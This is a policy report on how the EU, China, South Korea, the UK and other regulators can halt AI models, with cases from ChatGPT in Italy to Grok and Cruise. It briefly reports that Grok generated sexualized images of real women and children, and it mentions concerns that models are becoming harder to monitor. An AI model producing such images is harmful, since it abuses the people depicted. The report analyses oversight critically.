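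In a further request in November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month.

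### Is the AI Office too cautious?

Critics wanted the Office to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind a letter to the Commission, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The groups argued that companies would take the rules seriously only if the Commission was willing to impose penalties. Four months later, the Office has asked many questions but has not publicly used its powers to test a model or request a withdrawal.

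The Office's preference for dialogue is a reasonable starting point. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, and engineers can often settle a technical question faster in a meeting than lawyers can in a formal case. But dialogue lets companies delay. The Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission had no power to require access then, but it does now. Its response to the incomplete documents about the summer's incidents suggests it will use at least the mildest of its formal powers.

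The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests that the AI Office is not unusually slow. The main duties under that law began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. The AI Office would be moving at a similar pace if it opened a case in December 2026. Christoph notes that none of the early platform cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that they still made platforms take the law more seriously. This pace is less reassuring for dangerous models, which could cause harm in the year or more before a fine.

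Politics may also make the Commission cautious. In July it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. There is no public evidence that the threat has held back the AI Office, but nearly all the leading frontier developers are American, and a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would risk a similar reaction.

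Staffing is a more concrete problem. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Platform regulators had a larger team and years of experience with competition cases.

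At the same time, the Omnibus gave the Office more systems to supervise. It requires the Office to have "adequate resources" but gives no number and leaves the money to the normal budget process. Touzet advised concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems sensible for a team of this size.

Without enough experts, the Office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, and fines for misleading information deter lying only if someone is likely to notice. The Future Society, Pour Demain, other groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this reliance on companies in an open letter to EU leaders. They asked for the ability to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, withdrawals and fines where necessary.

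A larger staff would not give the Office the right to approve models before release. The Next Web reported that the Commission can demand to evaluate models "before regional release", but Articles 91 to 93 do not require a provider to wait for the outcome of any evaluation. Providers must notify the Commission while a model is still in development, so the Office can start asking questions early, but a provider can release the model even if it has not yet answered them.

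The AI Office is seeking experts' advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The Office could use the evaluations' findings to request changes, but it would need a new law to require its consent before a launch.

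## How do China, South Korea and the United Kingdom approve or stop AI services?

In China, public AI services that could influence opinion must complete a government filing, which can take months. South Korea lets companies launch without approval, but since January 2026 a minister has been able to order them to correct breaches of its AI law. The United Kingdom has neither a filing requirement nor a general power to stop a model. It relies on companies to let a government institute test their models.

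### How does a Chinese chatbot get to market?

Seven Chinese government departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), which also polices online speech. The measures require a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing (translation in AGORA, 2023). An earlier draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for an assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording covers fewer services but is vague, and it would almost certainly apply to a general chatbot that can discuss politics.

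The Measures mention only an algorithm filing, which describes the algorithm behind a service. Companies have ten working days after launch to submit it, so it cannot prevent a launch. The more important step is a separate model filing, which a guide from the city of Guangzhou, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes as a filing for going online. The provincial CAC office forwards the company's application to the national CAC, which publishes a filing number if the application succeeds.

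An app that merely calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a registration with the local CAC office. For example, a company that trains its own model and offers it as a tutoring chatbot must file the model nationally, but a second company whose homework app sends pupils' questions to the same model registers the app locally. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

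By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so the CAC accepted nearly 500 new services in ten months. The latest batch included three services that run on phones and one designed to interact like a person. China has had separate rules for such human-like services since July, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

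### What the Chinese tests measure

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to assess a service. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the pass marks. The company builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and draws random samples from them.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
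|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers are free of them |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse anything politically sensitive.

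Most of the 31 risks concern the content the model generates. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, promoting separatism and spreading obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services like medical advice.

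The standard also bars companies from training on a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". Companies must check the model for backdoors, monitor attempts to attack it and repeat the safety assessment after an important update. These security measures are useful, but they mainly protect the model and its users.

The standard's 31 risks do not include a model's ability to hack computers, help design a pathogen, deceive its developer or escape its controls. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as illegal content, but the standard doesn't measure how much the model would help a skilled attacker. It has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities comparable to OpenAI's. Chinese companies may test for these dangers anyway, but the standard does not require it.

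The tests are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that developers are responsible for running them, and that the standard is not legally binding, although it may become so in practice. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other AI companies helped government bodies draft it. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter requirements are enforceable, given the intense competition and rapid release of new models in China.

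### Is the filing really a licence?

ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a disagreement between two specialists on Chinese AI policy over whether China's registration of AI services amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing in practice.

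Sheehan's description fits the model filing better, while Zhang's fits the local registration of apps. A model filing goes to the national regulator. Beijing's authorities cut the average wait to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Filing would not take that long if the authorities only had to receive a form.

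The CAC publishes the services it accepts but not the ones it rejects, so it is hard to judge how strict it is. No refusal of a well-known service is publicly documented. The nearest example is Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which received Chinese approval only in July 2026, well over a year after its American launch. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reports that Apple will work with Baidu and Alibaba to provide it. The delay kept the features off Chinese iPhones much as a refusal would have, but it is unclear how much of the delay was due to the regulator and how much to Apple's need for local partners.

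### Taking a service down

Under the Measures, authorities apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn a company or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. The CAC can also have other agencies use "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which would allow them to block it.

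Two cases that the CAC publicised in September 2026 show how much discretion officials have. In Sichuan, they ordered a company to take down a text and image generator that ran inside the messaging service WeChat. The company had not labelled the output as AI-generated or carried out the required security assessment. In Jiangsu, they warned a company that ran two websites passing users' questions to several AI models, also without an assessment. They ordered it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible, but the notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网, *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例*, 2026) does not mention a shutdown. The missing labels may explain the harsher treatment in Sichuan.

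The CAC also runs mass campaigns. Between April and early July 2026, it acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, 新华网 reported. Its targets included companies that had failed to file or register, but it gave no separate figure for them. The next phase focused more on fake or harmful content and covered more than 2,400 websites and apps by September. Services that refused to correct violations faced fines, removal from app stores or closure, according to 新华网.

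App stores help enforce the rules. Huawei's store now checks AI filings and labels when it reviews apps, so a developer without a filing may be unable to reach customers even if no official has noticed its app. The cases that the CAC has publicised from these efforts mostly involve small services and social media accounts, and none describes officials suspending a leading developer's main model.

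### Models that China does not check

The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore use its most capable model internally without filing it.

The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023) warned that selling only to businesses does not guarantee an exemption, because a business might use the model to serve the public, for instance in a customer service chatbot. A test version could also count as a public service once it had enough users. A company that kept a model for its own engineers would still be outside these rules, whereas California requires large developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use.

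A broader Chinese law may close this gap. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. China still has no national law devoted to AI, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网). The justice minister had already promised in March to speed up research on such legislation. Because the life cycle starts long before a public launch, the new standards could cover training and internal use, but Wang did not commit to this or give a date for the law.

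### South Korea: launch first, correct later

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the AI industry and imposes safety duties. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the Act, but companies do not need the ministry's permission to release a model.

The Act calls AI "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, hiring, lending and energy. The company decides whether its system qualifies, and can ask the minister to confirm. If it does, the company must manage the system's risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and keep records of these measures. The company is also supposed to try to get the system certified before launch, but certification is not compulsory.

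Developers of the largest models have separate duties. These start at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, about the same threshold as California's, and further criteria on a system's technology and risk also apply. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way of handling safety incidents, and send the results to the minister, who does not have to approve them before a release.

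The minister can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The company may be able to comply without withdrawing its product. For example, a company that had failed to label AI-generated images could add the labels. A developer that had not properly assessed a very large model might have to withdraw it until the assessment was complete, but the Act does not make this explicit.

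South Korea's penalties are small. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum for one violation in California. A developer that neglects its safety duties for a very large model can be fined only if the minister orders it to correct the problem and it disobeys.

The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. South Korea's power to halt AI is therefore largely untested. Supporters of the delay argued that start-ups needed time to understand the rules. This is a good reason to be lenient about labels, but a weaker reason to be lenient with the few companies able to train a model above the threshold.

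### The United Kingdom: tests without orders

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether frontier models could help with biological or chemical weapons or hacking, whether the models can act dangerously on their own, and how easily users can get past their safeguards. The institute can test models before or after release, but only with the access the developer agrees to give. The American testing agreements with CAISI work similarly.

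When the institute finds a problem, it tells the developer, which decides what to do. OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen reports in 2025 on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some led to fixes. Cooperation can therefore make a model safer before any regulator could finish a formal case. But the institute could not have delayed either release if OpenAI had ignored the reports.

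Ministers have no general power to do so either. British regulators can act within their own fields, as Ofcom, the communications regulator, did over Grok under online safety law. But a model unusually good at hacking might not break any of the rules they enforce.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms that July in the King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described a bill that would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill, and Britain still has no such law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has twice introduced his own bill to create an AI authority,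 without government backing.

Kyle's proposal would have prevented developers from avoiding an embarrassing test by refusing to give officials access to a model. It would not necessarily have created a licence, because developers can be required to allow testing without having to wait for approval.

### Does China have a licence that democracies lack?

The table compares the three countries' powers to halt AI, using the six questions from the start.

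| | China | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | The CAC, its local offices and other departments | The science minister | Nobody, for AI models in general |
| What triggers it? | A missing filing or assessment, illegal content or another breach | A breach of the AI Basic Act | No legal trigger; the institute can report a problem |
| What proof does it need? | A breach; to suspend a service under the Measures, also a refusal to correct it or a serious case | Evidence of a breach | None set, because there is no order to justify |
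| How fast does it act? | The Measures set no deadline | The Act sets no general deadline, and the grace period slows enforcement | As fast as the company chooses |
| Whom does it reach? | Services for the mainland public, including foreign ones | Companies whose AI affects the Korean market or users, including foreign ones | Companies that agree to testing |
| How is it reviewed or ended? | The company corrects the breach; the Measures have no appeal procedure of their own | The company complies, or challenges the order under ordinary administrative law | There is no order to appeal |

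China's model filing for public chatbots works much like a licence, and neither South Korea nor Britain has an equivalent. But democracies do require approval for some AI. The EU will require outside assessment of some biometric systems, and American officials influenced the release of GPT-5.6 without any licensing law.

The claim is more misleading about dangerous capabilities. If a Chinese company built a model like Plover, the imaginary one that helps to break into a hospital's network about once in every fifty attempts, the required tests might not include that kind of attack. Even if every question in the main sample tested for it, a 2% failure rate would be well within the 10% that the standard allows. The company would be more likely to fail because of the model's answers about politics. In South Korea, a company might have to assess the hacking risk and report it to the minister,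 but could release the model without waiting for a reply. In Britain, the institute would probably recognise the danger if the company gave it access, but could only ask for a fix.

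## How have regulators stopped AI products under laws not written for AI?

Regulators have halted AI products under laws on personal data, consumer protection, online content and road safety. Some acted within days, and one ended a robotaxi business. Nearly all of these halts concerned privacy, illegal content or physical accidents, and none concerned an AI model's ability to hack computers or help design a weapon.

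The table lists the main cases. The trigger is the event or practice that the regulator objected to, which it sometimes discovered much later.

| Case | Trigger | Legal power | Trigger to halt | Length of halt | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | EU privacy law | 10 days | 4 weeks | Privacy notices, an opt-out and age checks |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Poor answers to questions sent on 28 January 2025 | EU privacy law | 2 days | No end date | Not known to have ended |
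| Grok's training, Ireland | Use of Europeans' posts from 7 May 2024 | Urgent court application under privacy law | 93 days | Permanent for the posts concerned | X's promise to the court settled the case |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | New privacy policy, 26 June 2024 | Preventive order under privacy law | 6 days | 59 days | A compliance plan |
| Everalbum, US | Misleading users about face recognition, from 2017 | Consumer protection law | About 4 years | Permanent deletion of models | Does not apply |
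| WW, US | Collecting children's data through an app relaunched in 2019 | Children's privacy law | About 2½ years | Permanent deletion of models | Does not apply |
| Rite Aid, US | False face-recognition matches, 2012 to 2020 | Consumer protection law | More than 3 years after use stopped | 5 years | Due to expire |
| Grok, Indonesia | Sexual images, from late December 2025 | Rules on online content | About 2 weeks | 22 days | A written commitment from X |
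| Grok, Malaysia | The same | Communications law | About 2 weeks | 12 days | New safeguards |
| Grok, UK and EU | The same | Online safety laws | No halt ordered by early December 2026 | None | Both investigations are still open |
| Cruise robotaxis, California | Accident, 2 October 2023 | Permit rules | 22 days | Never lifted | The owner closed the business |

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58 lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data, even while still investigating. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for the full board.

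Besides citing the leak, the Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. The order restricted only the use of Italians' data, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without that data, so it blocked Italian users.

In April the Garante listed the changes that would let ChatGPT return. OpenAI published clearer privacy information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service was back on 28 April.

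The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

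The court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base at the time of the leak, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante imposed the fine.

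PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the ruling exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement. A company under investigation could apparently change its regulator by opening an office in another country. This matters more for fines than for emergency halts, because the GDPR still lets any national regulator take urgent measures in its own country for up to three months.

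### DeepSeek is blocked after two days

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply completely insufficient in its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and on 30 January it ordered them to stop using the data of people in Italy.

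DeepSeek's app had by then disappeared from the Apple and Google stores, but people in Italy could still reach its website. The Garante therefore concluded that the companies were offering the service in Italy, as Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains. Neither company had a base in the EU, so the Garante did not have to leave the case to another country's regulator.

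Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order against DeepSeek, took effect as soon as the companies received it and has no end date. OpenAI had accepted that it needed to satisfy the Garante and restored its service within a month. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it, so there was little to negotiate.

The order also covers only the service that DeepSeek runs. People can still run DeepSeek's open-weight model on their own computers, which would keep their data out of China. That would remove much of the privacy problem, but it would not reduce the risk from any dangerous abilities the model might have.

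### Ireland and Brazil interrupt training

In 2024 two regulators objected to companies' use of social media posts to train AI. They left the companies' existing chatbots online.

X had been using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X because the company's European base is in Dublin, made an urgent application to the High Court. X warned that it might be unable to serve European users if it lost, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*. But on 8 August it agreed to stop using posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August.

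The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced on 4 September that X had made this promise permanent and that the case was over. X had been using the posts for almost three months before it stopped, so they may already have influenced a model. The court never decided whether X's use of the posts was lawful.

On 26 June 2024, Meta's new privacy policy took effect, letting it train AI on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. Six days later, on 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend this part of the policy or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The order was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can impose before it finishes an investigation. The ANPD rejected Meta's claim to have a "legitimate interest" in using the data, especially when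 the data was sensitive.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July but gave the company five more working days to prove it had stopped. Meta also suspended some of its generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp. A year of the daily fines would have cost Meta only about $3.3 million, so it probably complied for other reasons, such as avoiding a longer dispute with a regulator in a large market.

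On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, explain its plans more clearly and let people refuse, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil*. The order changed the terms on which Meta could train its AI but did not keep Brazilians' posts out of the training data. Britain's privacy regulator got a similar result with only a request. Meta paused training there and resumed after changing how people could object, according to Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024).

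Ronaldo Lemos, of a Brazilian think tank on technology and society, objected that the ANPD had punished Meta for being open. He told Fortune (2024) that Meta was the only large technology company to announce clearly in advance that it would use such data, and predicted that others would now say less. His worry is reasonable, because the ANPD could probably not have acted within six days if Meta had kept quiet. A stronger duty to disclose the sources of training data would reduce the problem, because companies could then also be penalised for saying nothing.

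### Can a regulator make a company destroy its model?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete AI models, mainly under a century-old ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It usually investigates a company and then negotiates a settlement, which becomes a binding order.

Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up the gains from wrongdoing. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner when the agency began using it, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm built with it. According to Mintz (2024), she said the FTC's authority to order this remedy came from its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation".

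The FTC first used model deletion as a remedy in 2019, but the case that drew AI lawyers' attention was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about when face recognition was switched on and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, it had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the settlement as a sign that regulators would not hesitate to order a model deleted.

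WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a weight-loss app called Kurbo for children as young as eight. The government accused the company of collecting children's data without proper parental consent. In March 2022 WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms based on it.

A company can treat a fine as a business cost if its model earns more than the fine. Deletion is a strong deterrent because the company loses the model itself, however valuable it has become, but the penalty can be out of proportion to the violation. Engineers cannot reliably remove one person's data from a trained model, so the company would usually have to train a new one. For a frontier model trained on trillions of words, the company could lose an enormous investment because of a tiny share of the data.

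*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* concludes that forcing a company to delete a model is often inappropriate. Regulators first used this remedy against models built with unlawfully collected data, but they and private litigants have since sought it against AI that causes harm through its use. Deletion makes less sense in these later cases, because the company could use another model in the same way. A ban on that use would deal with the harm more directly.

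Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. False matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. In December 2023 the FTC banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and the models developed from them. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system, so the ban kept the company from resuming. It closed its last shops in 2025, while the ban was still in force.

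The FTC can still use this remedy but appears to be moving away from it. Commissioner Mark Meador said in spring 2026 that all options remained open but that a remedy had to "actually solve the problem", Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reported. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over their data practices that required no payment or data deletion. The FTC is not publicly known to have made a major AI company delete a model in 2025 or 2026.

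In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. The agency set that order aside a year later. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, had opposed the ban from the start, arguing that an AI tool should not be treated as illegal merely because someone might misuse it, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*. The reversal fit the Trump administration's policy of removing what it sees as barriers to AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) traces that policy to an executive order that Trump signed in his first week back in office.

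### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X asked Grok to alter photos of women and children, and it produced images showing them undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that they were the first countries to do so. Both governments can tell internet providers to cut off a service that carries prohibited content, so they did not need xAI's cooperation or a finding about how its model worked.

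Malaysia unblocked Grok on 23 January, and Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would restore access. X had given the Indonesian government a written commitment to strengthen safeguards, limit some features and respond faster to misuse, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Indonesia kept Grok under supervision, and VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* quotes an official as saying that the decision was not an unconditional relaxation.

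In Britain, Ofcom also reacted quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X then announced measures to stop people from editing photos into explicit images. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It dropped its examination of X's duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see some of it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), if Ofcom finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one.

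Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service, but it cannot block one itself. The court must be satisfied that blocking is a proportionate way to prevent significant harm.

The law also limits which companies Ofcom can investigate. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that Ofcom's case covers X, where people shared the images, but not xAI. The Online Safety Act treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post. But according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

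The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation will also examine whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's features. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases but has not announced any against Grok. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

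Vergnolle argues that X should have identified the danger itself. None of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She questions whether Europe needed the AI Act's new ban on such image generators or just better enforcement of existing rules. Her criticism is convincing for X, because these images were already illegal and the platform already had a duty to limit them. The new ban is still useful for image generators that are not part of a large platform.

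### Medical software and driverless cars

Some AI products need a permit before anyone can use them. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Makers usually get clearance by showing that a new device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Riskier devices need stronger clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

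The FDA can also act after a device has been sold. If the device is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death, the FDA can order the maker to stop distributing it and, after giving the maker a chance to be heard, order a recall. Makers usually recall faulty devices voluntarily, without being ordered to.

Whether a product needs authorisation depends on what it is for. A developer needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a model as a tool for diagnosing strokes, but usually doesn't need it to offer the same model in a general chatbot, even though people may ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

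Regulators can quickly withdraw a permit for driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies can carry paying passengers. In August 2023 it let Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its driverless fleet at the DMV's request.

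On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use on 24 October, with immediate effect. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had initially shown it video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

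Cruise could still test its cars with safety drivers in California, but within days it stopped driverless operations across the United States. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. The DMV never restored the driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

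The accident alone might have led to a shorter suspension. A permit system depends on companies telling regulators what went wrong, and a software update could not restore the DMV's trust. Because Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate, the DMV could suspend the company without first going to court or negotiating a settlement. Cruise then had to persuade the DMV that its cars were safe.

### What makes a halt fast?

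The fastest regulators acted before they had proved a breach. Italy and Brazil used provisional or urgent powers, and Indonesia blocked Grok before discussing safeguards. These powers require less evidence because the halt is supposed to be temporary or easy to reverse. Ofcom, by contrast, has to gather evidence, reach a provisional view and hear X's reply before making a final decision. The FTC took years because it investigated past conduct and then negotiated.

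But a regulator must also be willing to use an urgent power. The European Commission has one it could use against Grok, but it has been more cautious than Indonesia. This may partly be because X changed the feature in January, which reduced the immediate danger. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from the US government to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

Most of the products were easier to stop because they were online services that companies could switch off or governments could block. The problems that prompted regulators to act were also easy to recognise. The Garante could know that ChatGPT had leaked conversation titles without testing GPT-3.5, and officials could see what Grok was producing by looking at X.

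A regulator that acts fast is more likely to halt something it would have allowed after a full investigation. Brazil let Meta resume training after 59 days, so if the halt was a mistake, Meta had lost some time. A mistaken order to delete a model would be much harder to undo, which is a good reason for the FTC to investigate first.

### Why do most halts end in a deal?

In most of these cases the company could fix the problem and keep offering the product. The Garante complained that OpenAI had not informed people or checked their ages, so adding notices and age checks was an obvious fix. Privacy laws generally aim to make companies use data properly rather than to keep products off the market. A permanent ban would also have taken away a service that many people wanted.

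A deal also lets both sides avoid a court ruling that might go against them. The Garante negotiated ChatGPT's compliance within a month, but a court overturned the whole of the fine it imposed later. X avoided a judgment that could have restricted its training much more widely.

The disadvantage is that the legal question often stays open. Neither the Irish case nor the Italian one established whether the companies could legally train on people's data without asking them. The next regulator has to negotiate again, and other companies learn only what one regulator accepted.

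### A poor fit for dangerous capabilities

Larkfield's imaginary model Plover, which can help to break into a hospital's network, would be hard to stop under any of these laws if Larkfield had trained it on lawfully obtained data and described it honestly. A privacy regulator would have little to object to, because Plover's hacking ability does not depend on misusing personal data. The hospital might have to report a data breach after an attack, but that would not give the regulator an obvious case against Larkfield.

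The FTC could argue that releasing Plover with weak safeguards was unfair to consumers. It would have to show that the release was likely to cause them substantial harm, that they could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. The Rytr reversal suggests that the current FTC would be reluctant to make this argument about a tool with many legitimate uses. The FTC would have an easier case if Larkfield had advertised Plover as unable to help hackers.

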